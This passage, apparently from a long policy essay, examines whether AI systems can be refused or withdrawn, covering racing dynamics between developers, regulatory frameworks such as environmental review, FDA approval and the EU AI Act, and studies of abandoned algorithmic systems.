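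Sacks also objected that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He is right, as Anthropic showed by delaying its next model. But one company's delay doesn't bind the others, and the employees and Amodei were asking for something that would. If companies say the decision belongs to the government, while a presidential adviser says safety is up to developers (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), companies and the government can each wait for the other to act while the models still come out.

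The speed of AI development makes this problem worse. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A company that believes governments are this slow cannot expect a law before its next few releases. A September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website asks developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, with independent verification, because AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. The letter does not treat this agreement as a substitute for law.

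### The same argument between countries

Governments can make the same argument about each other that companies make about their competitors. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, starts from the premise that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI. It recommends removing regulations, building data centres faster and exporting American AI to allies. Federal experts would test leading models for national security risks, but the plan sets no level of risk at which the country would not use a model. It also recommends denying advanced chips to rivals, which assumes that governments can hold back AI at least in other countries.

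Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, rests on a more modest claim of inevitability. Clifford wanted the country to be an "AI maker" rather than an "AI taker". Britain has much less influence than the United States over whether anyone builds powerful AI, so its government has better grounds for assuming that someone will. But it can still decide which systems its own police, hospitals and employers use. The plan encourages public bodies to try AI products and expand the ones that work, so they could drop a product after a failed trial. It offers no comparable way to decide that the public should do without a product that works.

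The US government has held up models from two of its leading AI companies, even though it described itself as being in a race. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models later became available again. The government acted with few rules and little transparency.

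The White House then chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. In December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

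An auditor may well find a model dangerous, and a board committee could then decide to withhold it. But the accord has no penalties, so the company still makes the final decision, which was supposed to pass to the state on the grounds that "we cannot stop alone."

Countries have no higher authority to pass the decision to, so they would have to reach agreements with each other. The United States and China made a modest start in September 2026 by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei acknowledges that an agreement to slow down would be much harder to verify.

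### A model of racing and shared hazard

Gan's paper is mainly an economic model of how much difference a binding rule could make. In the model, three equal developers go through a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

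Delay can reduce the danger because safety knowledge builds up and makes later models safer. But a developer has two reasons to hurry. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each developer also bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all.

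Gan works out how much danger another month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the three developers' joint payoff, this hurdle equals the monthly discount rate, *r*. For a developer in a race, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how strongly arrival dates affect the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second, which comes from the contest, is 7.5 per cent. The total of about 8.3 per cent is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

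| Situation | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but arrival dates matter half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| They choose separately, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

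These numbers illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set *κ* so that racing developers would choose to spend 50 per cent. The contest therefore plays a large role partly because of how the numbers were chosen.

In the model, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. But if each developer first has to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. So the contest matters a great deal in the model, but Gan's headline figure of over 90 per cent depends on removing the contest first and on a very high initial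 danger.

Governments could weaken the contest without limiting the pace of development directly. If every developer had to publish its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all three would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later AI model might also help, because releasing first would then be less of an advantage.

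The accord does neither, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but racing developers would offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If all three raised their safety share to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed.

In the same model, if one developer alone cut its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals would slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points, to 57 per cent. Gan stresses that this is only about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. But the drop is still very large, and most of it does not depend on how the rivals respond. If they had carried on at 50 per cent, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the developer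 would no longer be adding its third of the danger. This reasoning applies better to accidents than to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can turn to a rival's model. On these assumptions, "we cannot stop alone" is true of the industry's race, but a company that stops alone and gives up its chance at the prize still does a great deal of good.

The model can't be used to decide whether anyone should build such AI, because every developer in it must do some capability research, as in the racing experiment where both buttons built the technology, and every takeoff that avoids catastrophe ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. Gan also counts only what the developers stand to gain or lose. The calculation leaves out patients who would die waiting 69 months for a cure and members of the public whom a catastrophe would kill.

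## Frameworks in which refusing deployment is a possible result

In Gan's model, nobody can decide against building advanced AI. Many real procedures do let someone reject a technology, and several are older than the AI industry. They differ in who decides, who has to supply the proof, what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and whether anyone has ever used them to reject a technology.

The default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose our vendor can't tell whether its emotion scores harm applicants. If the default is permission, the vendor can sell the scores while researchers argue. If the default is refusal, applicants aren't scored in the meantime, but employers who would have found the scores useful have to wait.

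### Environmental review and the option of doing nothing

The best-known duty to consider doing nothing comes from American environmental law. A federal agency that plans a major action, such as permitting a road or a mine, must first publish a detailed statement of any significant environmental effects. The current text of US Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires the agency to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" in the statement and, for a "no action alternative", to analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action".

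Congress added these words in 2023. Before that, as Legal Planet's *did anyone in congress read this law before it was passed* (2024) points out, the law just said "alternatives", and the duty to include "the alternative of no action" came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued in 1978. The new wording is awkward because it requires alternatives to "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", which doing nothing rarely does when the proposal is, for example, a road.

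The Council on Environmental Quality removed the regulations effective 11 April 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents this as a cure for slow permits. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the council explained that it had no authority to bind other agencies once President Trump had revoked a 1977 order by President Carter. Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" when reviewing environmental impact statements. The no-action alternative therefore remains in the statute, but the council's regulations no longer support it and courts defer more to agencies.

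Critics object that the option of doing nothing is a formality. The council writes that the law "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes", so an agency can find that doing nothing would be best for the environment and still go ahead with the project. The company that wants the project may draft the environmental impact statement, although the agency must evaluate it independently. Agencies can also define a project's purpose so that doing nothing cannot achieve it. In a 1991 case about an airport in Toledo, Ohio, the Federal Aviation Administration had studied only two options in depth, expanding the airport and doing nothing. It had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub there, and a federal appeals court accepted this.

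Agencies have sometimes refused a project after an environmental review, though a new administration can reverse the decision. In June 2024 the Bureau of Land Management selected the no-action alternative for the Ambler Road, a planned 211-mile route to copper deposits in Alaska, partly because the road would harm hunting and fishing by Alaska Native communities. The bureau had approved the road in 2020 under the previous administration, and President Trump ordered its approval again in October 2025.

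The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* finds many instances in which review improved a project's design, which is a real benefit but concerns how to build rather than whether to. An AI ethics form with a "do not deploy" box would probably work similarly. Someone would have to write down what would happen without the system, but the form would seldom stop a manager who had already decided to deploy it.

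### Medicines and the burden of proof

Drug regulators refuse new drugs by default, but American law did not always require this. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept replying that the application was incomplete, and each reply restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

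This refusal depended on one official who was willing to keep objecting. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The manufacturer must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, not only that it is safe.

The FDA often refuses to approve new drugs, at least at first. In a 2014 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Leonard Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new kinds of drug that the agency first received between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 on the first attempt and another 71 later. The other 80, about a quarter, had not been approved by the end of the study. These figures leave out drugs that companies abandoned earlier because they did not expect approval, so the approval requirement probably prevents more launches than the refusals counted here.

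Refusing a drug can also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, and that the loss to patients outweighed what they saved by avoiding ineffective ones. Later comparisons with Britain, where new drugs also became scarcer in those years, suggested that the law explained only part of the fall. The loss caused by the law may still have been large, but it is hard to see because patients who would have recovered with an unavailable drug don't know it.

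How strict a default should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a product does more harm than good, *H* the loss from releasing a harmful product and *B* the loss from withholding a good one. Withholding is better on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means if

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If releasing a harmful product is four times as bad as withholding a good one, withholding is better whenever the chance of harm is above 20 per cent. If withholding a good product is four times as bad as releasing a harmful one, which might be true of captions for deaf viewers, the threshold is 80 per cent. Waiting for more evidence also has some value, since releasing a product later is usually easier than undoing its effects.

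For emotion scores, *B* looks small, because recruiters can interview people without them. A rule like the FDA's would require the vendor to show that the scores work. This would be difficult because a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to what people feel. Such a rule fits general-purpose language models less well, because a drug trial tests one treatment for one condition, whereas a model has thousands of uses and its maker could not run a trial for each.

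### A geoengineering trial that its own team cancelled

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Its engineers planned a small field trial in which a balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose to spray about 150 litres of water over a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water would have harmed nobody, but people objected to the technology the trial might lead to, so engineering the trial better could not have answered their objection.

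The research council paying for the project therefore set up a "stage gate", a point at which an independent panel would advise on whether the trial should proceed. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, two of whom had helped to run the process, described it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The team had to satisfy five criteria:

- it had identified the trial's risks and could manage them;
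- the trial complied with regulations;
- the team had a plan for explaining the project's nature and purpose clearly;
- it had described possible applications and effects, and had ways to keep reviewing them;
- it had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel was broadly satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. The council postponed the trial that September, while campaign groups were calling for its cancellation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that people involved in the project had filed on technology similar to the trial's.

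The panel did not order the cancellation, and the protests and the patent dispute may have mattered more. But the review delayed the trial long enough for these concerns to affect the decision, and it included questions about purpose that a safety check would not have covered. The team continued its laboratory work and computer modelling, and the cancellation did not end outdoor research for good. In 2025 another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backed a programme that included small outdoor geoengineering experiments.

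A company could copy the stage gate for AI, but SPICE had the advantage of a funder that could withhold permission and had no product to sell.

### AI frameworks that ask whether to proceed

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, includes stopping as a possible result, unlike many company toolkits. One of its steps is to determine whether a system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Another is to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems". If a system's risks are unacceptable, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be managed.

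These instructions are sensible but voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. Our vendor could complete every step, decide to tolerate emotion scores, and still have followed the framework correctly. It would not have to tell anyone what it had decided. The framework therefore allows a company to refuse deployment but gives outsiders no reason to expect a refusal.

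US federal agencies must stop using any "high-impact" AI system that does not meet the minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines high-impact systems as those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

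An agency that has not done the required work may not keep using a system while it catches up, which reverses the usual default. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency also judges its own compliance. It may even keep a system it should never have had, as long as it has tested, assessed and supervised the system and the system passes. Agencies' published AI inventories can include retired systems, but retirement is weak evidence of refusal, since an agency may have bought something better.

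The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. Article 16 of the treaty obliges governments to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like the American environmental statute, it requires governments to consider refusal but does not require them to refuse. The treaty does not apply to national defence. It binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council members.

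To help with such assessments, the Council adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It begins with an analysis of the system's context, which is also meant to help teams make an initial judgment about whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem. Teams then consult the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. Considering whether to use AI at the start avoids the late reviews that company ethics specialists complained about. But the other three stages concern a system that has passed the first, and HUDERIA does not itself give anyone the power to stop a project.

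### The European Union's prohibitions

The EU's AI Act goes further by banning some uses. Its bans include versions of several red lines that the Commission's expert group had dropped. In July 2026 lawmakers added two prohibitions to the original eight. The table summarises the prohibitions in Article 5, based on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

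| Prohibited practice | Main limit on the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time | Applies only if the score leads to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment |
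| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases from scraped pictures | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Allows some labelling of lawful data and some police uses |
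| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allows three purposes, with authorisation |
| Making intimate images of identifiable people without consent (new) | Depends partly on the system's safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material (new) | Depends partly on the system's safeguards; allows some legal defences |

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a company may build a prohibited system in its laboratory. Article 5's prohibitions apply to deployment. One of the Act's aims, stated in Article 1, is to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI.

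For most listed practices, nobody has to show that a particular product does harm. The ban on inferring emotions at work, for example, has covered our vendor's scores since February 2025, however accurate they are, and the Commission's guidelines count job applicants as part of the workplace. The rest of the vendor's software falls under the conditions for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, the July changes postponed those conditions by 16 months for uses such as hiring but did not roll back anything already in force, including this ban.

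Where national law allows it, police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. A judge or independent authority must first find that the use is necessary and proportionate, which puts the burden of proof on the police. They must consider the harm "that would be caused if the system were not used", much as an American agency considers taking no action, but here a separate body can refuse permission. In an emergency, police can start first and ask for permission within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

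Some prohibitions on such lists cover real businesses. Clearview AI had built a database of billions of faces from pictures on the internet, and companies were selling emotion recognition to employers and call centres. Critics suspect that lawmakers ban products nobody sells, and the wording of other prohibitions gives them some support. A vendor of crime-prediction software can avoid the ban by adding a fact about the suspect's conduct to the personality profile, since the prohibition covers predictions based "solely" on profiling. A government can score its citizens if the consequences are proportionate and related to the behaviour.

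The new ban on sexual images also responds to an existing market. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that it followed outrage over pictures people had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls are 99 per cent of deepfake victims. When the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

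Michael McNamara, a member of the Parliament, called this ban a red line. That description fits an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs, because no safeguard would make it legal. But a general image generator is illegal only if people can easily and repeatedly make such pictures with it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so its developer can comply by adding filters. This seems a fair way to treat a product with many harmless uses, but it means the ban prohibits some products outright and only sets conditions on others.

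It is too early to know how often regulators will refuse anything under Article 5. Denmark's digital agency has announced that it completed its first inspections for prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026), but an inspection can find nothing wrong. Since August 2026 the Commission has had a separate power to restrict market access for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That power could keep a whole model out of Europe, whereas Article 5 bans particular uses.

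### Two approaches to military AI

Governments have taken both approaches to military AI, which the European law does not cover. In February 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Its non-binding measures for governments include training personnel, testing systems, reviewing the legality of weapons, and keeping the ability to respond to failures, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". A government could reject a weapon after a legal review, and a commander could switch one off, but the declaration does not list any weapons that nobody should build.

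The first version came closer to a red line because it asked states to keep humans in control of every action critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

The alternative is a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude one by 2026, and 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2024, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution. An expert group in Geneva has been drafting possible elements of an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to finish in time for that treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any major military power can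 block an agreement. As of December 2026, no treaty banning autonomous weapons is in force.

A ban on autonomous weapons could prohibit almost nothing, depending on how governments define the weapons. In 2018 China described the weapons it wanted to ban by five characteristics, including that no human could intervene at any point in their operation and that nobody could switch them off once they had started. Few generals would want a weapon that fit this description. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a much broader ban. It would cover autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, some of which armies might buy.

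In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had widely adopted them, by adding a protocol to the same convention. A Chinese company was already marketing such a device, and the United States cancelled one of its own laser programmes that year. But a blinding laser is a distinct object with limited military value, whereas autonomy is partly software that an army can add to an existing drone. On Dafoe's account of military competition, the weapons that give the greatest advantage should be the hardest to ban.

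### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | If nobody proves anything | Who has to show what | Who decides | Has anyone refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | The project may go ahead | The agency must study the effects, not prove safety | The agency | Yes, but the Ambler refusal was reversed |
| US medicines approval | No sale | The manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness | The FDA | Yes, often |
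| SPICE stage gate | The trial waits | The project team must meet five criteria | The funder, advised by a panel | The funder postponed; the team cancelled |
| NIST framework | The user chooses | The user sets its own standard | The user | Users need not say |
| US rules for high-impact federal AI | The agency must stop | The agency must complete the minimum practices | The agency, which can grant waivers | Hard to tell from inventories |
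| Council of Europe convention and HUDERIA | Use may continue | Governments must consider whether a ban is needed | Each government | Too new to judge |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Unlisted uses remain legal | Regulators must show that a use is on the list; police must justify live identification | Regulators, judges and courts | Too new to judge |
| Military declaration | Use may continue | Governments review legality themselves | Each government | Reviews are rarely public |
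| Proposed weapons treaty | Depends on the definitions | Not agreed | The states that join | Not in force; blinding lasers are a precedent |

The FDA has the clearest record of refusals. It refuses products by default, and it does not sell the products it decides on. One case cannot establish that this combination explains the refusals, and drugs are easier to test than most technologies. But the rest of the table is consistent with that explanation. Refusals are rare, temporary or invisible to outsiders where the organisation that wants the system also decides whether to deploy it. Among the AI frameworks, only the European prohibitions give an outside authority a predefined reason to refuse a product that works as intended.

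### Refusal by designers and researchers

In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman proposed three questions to help designers decide when not to design a technology. Would a low-tech or non-technical approach work equally well? Would the technology do more harm than the problem it addresses? Does it solve the problem itself, or only a version that a computer can handle?

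Emotion scoring does badly on all three questions. An interviewer can ask applicants why they want the job, the scores may exclude good candidates, and rating a face is easier for a computer than finding out who will work well. But Baumer and Silberman wrote the questions for designers, who can answer them correctly and still be overruled.

In January 2020, Solon Barocas, Asia Biega and colleagues held a session called *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They discussed when people in the field should reject a system rather than try to make it fairer. The session didn't create a procedure, so it gave nobody new power to refuse. For systems already in use, Chappidi and Singh describe Bhatt and Sargeant's proposal for "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation deliberately takes an algorithm out of service under certain conditions.

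Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, and her team hoped to improve the algorithms that advise American judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would treat the defendants as the source of danger and help sustain an unjust system. The team instead built a model to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). Barabas writes that "refusal is a beginning that starts with an end". On this view, declining one project should lead to work on the injustice behind it.

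The usual reply to refusal is the replaceability argument. Prospect discusses it in the case of prison design, where others may build worse cells if enlightened architects stay away. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects told its members that they may no longer design execution chambers or cells meant for long periods of solitary confinement. A rule that binds a whole profession partly answers the argument because it removes many of the likely replacements. The ban is evidence that a profession can adopt such a rule, but not that prisons have since built fewer of these rooms.

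Refusing to improve a bail algorithm could also harm defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to simulate an algorithm choosing whom to release. They estimated that the city could jail up to 42 per cent fewer people before trial without any increase in crime. If that is right, people who refuse to build such a tool should take into account the defendants who stay in jail as a result. Members of the public seem to recognise this kind of loss. In research by Mun and colleagues that Chappidi and Singh summarise, they disliked treating technology as a fix for everything, but also feared losing the benefits of some tools if nobody developed them.

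The estimate assumes that judges would follow the algorithm. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, examined Kentucky's requirement that judges consider a risk assessment. She found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The benefit that Barabas's team gave up was therefore probably much smaller than in the simulation. Anyone weighing a refusal needs an estimate of the system's effect in the courts that would use it, and a state could get one from a limited trial that it was prepared to end.

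## How often AI systems are refused or withdrawn, and why

Organisations have stopped AI systems during trials, before release and after years of use. These cases can test an inevitability claim only if the claim is specific. If a vendor drops its product, the claim "Employers in Ohio will be using our emotion scores next year" turns out false, but "Someone will eventually build software that reads emotions well" could still be true. Stopping one product also differs from delaying a capability or preventing it everywhere. Stopped products are easy to find, but cases in which people prevented a capability everywhere are rare and hard to interpret.

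### Why incident databases and developers give different reasons

Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned systems in two sources, one of which was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of harms and controversies involving AI and algorithms. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal" in its notes on how the responsible organisations had responded, and found 143 entries. They removed 52 because the case did not involve an AI system or nobody had really abandoned it. Organisations had stopped 77 of the remaining 91 systems, or 85 per cent, after deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and lack of money, time or expertise contributed to only 4.

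The other source was a survey of people who work on AI, recruited through professional networks. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, most of them before deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to 3 of the 12 decisions, and one of these concerns was a general unease about AI. Technical problems contributed to at least 11, and limited resources to 6. For example, one team wanted to identify ships with dangerous labour practices but had no reliable record of which ships had them.

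Respondents also described 5 systems that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but did not. None of these respondents gave an ethical reason. One had warned that software for extracting details from leases might invent some of the details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

For the database cases, the paper's text and summary table differ on some other counts. Feedback from users, campaigners and others contributed to 48 or 45 decisions, legal concerns to 38 or 37, technical problems to 26 or 23, and organisational problems to 3 or 10. None of these differences changes the contrast between the two samples.

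The contrast comes mostly from how each sample was collected. Suppose developers propose 1,000 systems. They drop 500 before release for technical or financial reasons and 20 for ethical ones, then launch the other 480, of which ten are withdrawn after scandals. An incident database will contain the ten scandals and little else, so nearly all the withdrawals it records will have ethical causes. A survey of developers will mostly find the 520 earlier decisions, 96 per cent of which had nothing to do with ethics. Both sources will be accurate about the cases they contain, but neither counts the proposals, so neither can show that 53 per cent of the proposed systems were dropped or withdrawn.

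We can't infer from Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases that organisations abandon about 4 per cent of AI systems, because their database covers systems that somebody complained about, and contributors may not record a withdrawal that happened years later. Respondents may also misremember why a project ended. If an ethics specialist like Kate, who avoided the word "ethics" with product teams, persuades a team to refuse a system, everyone else may remember the reason as technical.

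The survey still counts against the claim that a system will be deployed because a company has started building it. But it gives less support to people who object to systems that work, because a team that drops software that fails might have launched it if it had succeeded. In 3 of the 12 cases, respondents said buying an existing tool or hiring another developer was easier or cheaper, so those organisations may have ended their projects without giving up AI.

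### Public agencies and the campaigns against their systems

Government agencies leave more of a public record. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a trial and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition, that seemed to come before any use, although some police forces may already have tried the technology.

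The most common factor, in 31 cases, was officials' doubt that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26 decisions, critical journalism to 24, and legal action, which included new city bans, to 19. Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13. Most of the cases involved policing, the courts or welfare fraud, where mistakes can do great harm and people can't switch to another provider.

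How soon an agency stopped using a system depended partly on when it looked for problems. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a crime-prediction program, during a trial, and then decided not to adopt it. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly flagged thousands of people as having been overpaid benefits, ran for almost four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Those accused had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

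Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments. They divided a typical campaign into six phases, though some campaigns skipped phases or returned to earlier ones:

1. *Discovery*: people learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public found out.
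2. *Diagnosis*: critics gather evidence. Students in Pittsburgh used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing.
3. *Dissemination*: critics publicise what they have found, through protests, social media or the press.
4. *Dialogue*: the owner responds. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of its vice presidents accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation.
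5. *Decision*: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
6. *Death*: the owner shuts the system down and may compensate people. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

Of the 40 systems Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 had been abandoned. They chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had stopped using it, so the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often campaigns succeed.

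Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and some acted quickly. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about possible racial bias in a similar tool, Oregon decided to stop using an algorithm that screened child abuse reports. Court cases took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care the state had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

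Owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots more easily than systems that other work depended on. After a court ruled against an algorithm that allocated home care in Arkansas, officials had to create a new process quickly. Collingridge described this kind of lock-in, but an agency can reduce it by keeping a few trained staff and a plan for working without the software.

### Systems that came back

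Some systems continue under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Public records showed that PredPol had contracts, many of them undisclosed, with dozens of American cities. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and still maintains versions of the software.

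Chappidi and Singh call the return of an AI system "a likely outcome" of abandonment. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and resumed driving them in Pittsburgh. Several survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit an abandoned project when they had more time or staff.

Vendors often have little reason to give up a product that one customer has rejected. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three people whose care it had cut, while interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing. The relevant new laws that Johnson and colleagues identified all prohibited using a technology rather than developing it, so a vendor could keep its code and look for customers elsewhere.

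These returns are good evidence that cancelling a contract seldom ends the use of a technology, but cancelling can still benefit local residents. If Los Angeles stops using PredPol and buys no substitute, its residents are no longer subject to the system, even if police in another city adopt it. No rival has taken over that use, so *r* is zero in Los Angeles. A local refusal does much less against a harm that crosses borders, such as an engineered epidemic.

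A product can also return without the part that people objected to. Chappidi and Singh give the example of HireVue, a hiring software vendor that removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm and kept selling the rest. The change satisfied people who objected only to judging applicants by their faces, but did little for those who think employers should never rank applicants by computer.

### Facial recognition after 2020

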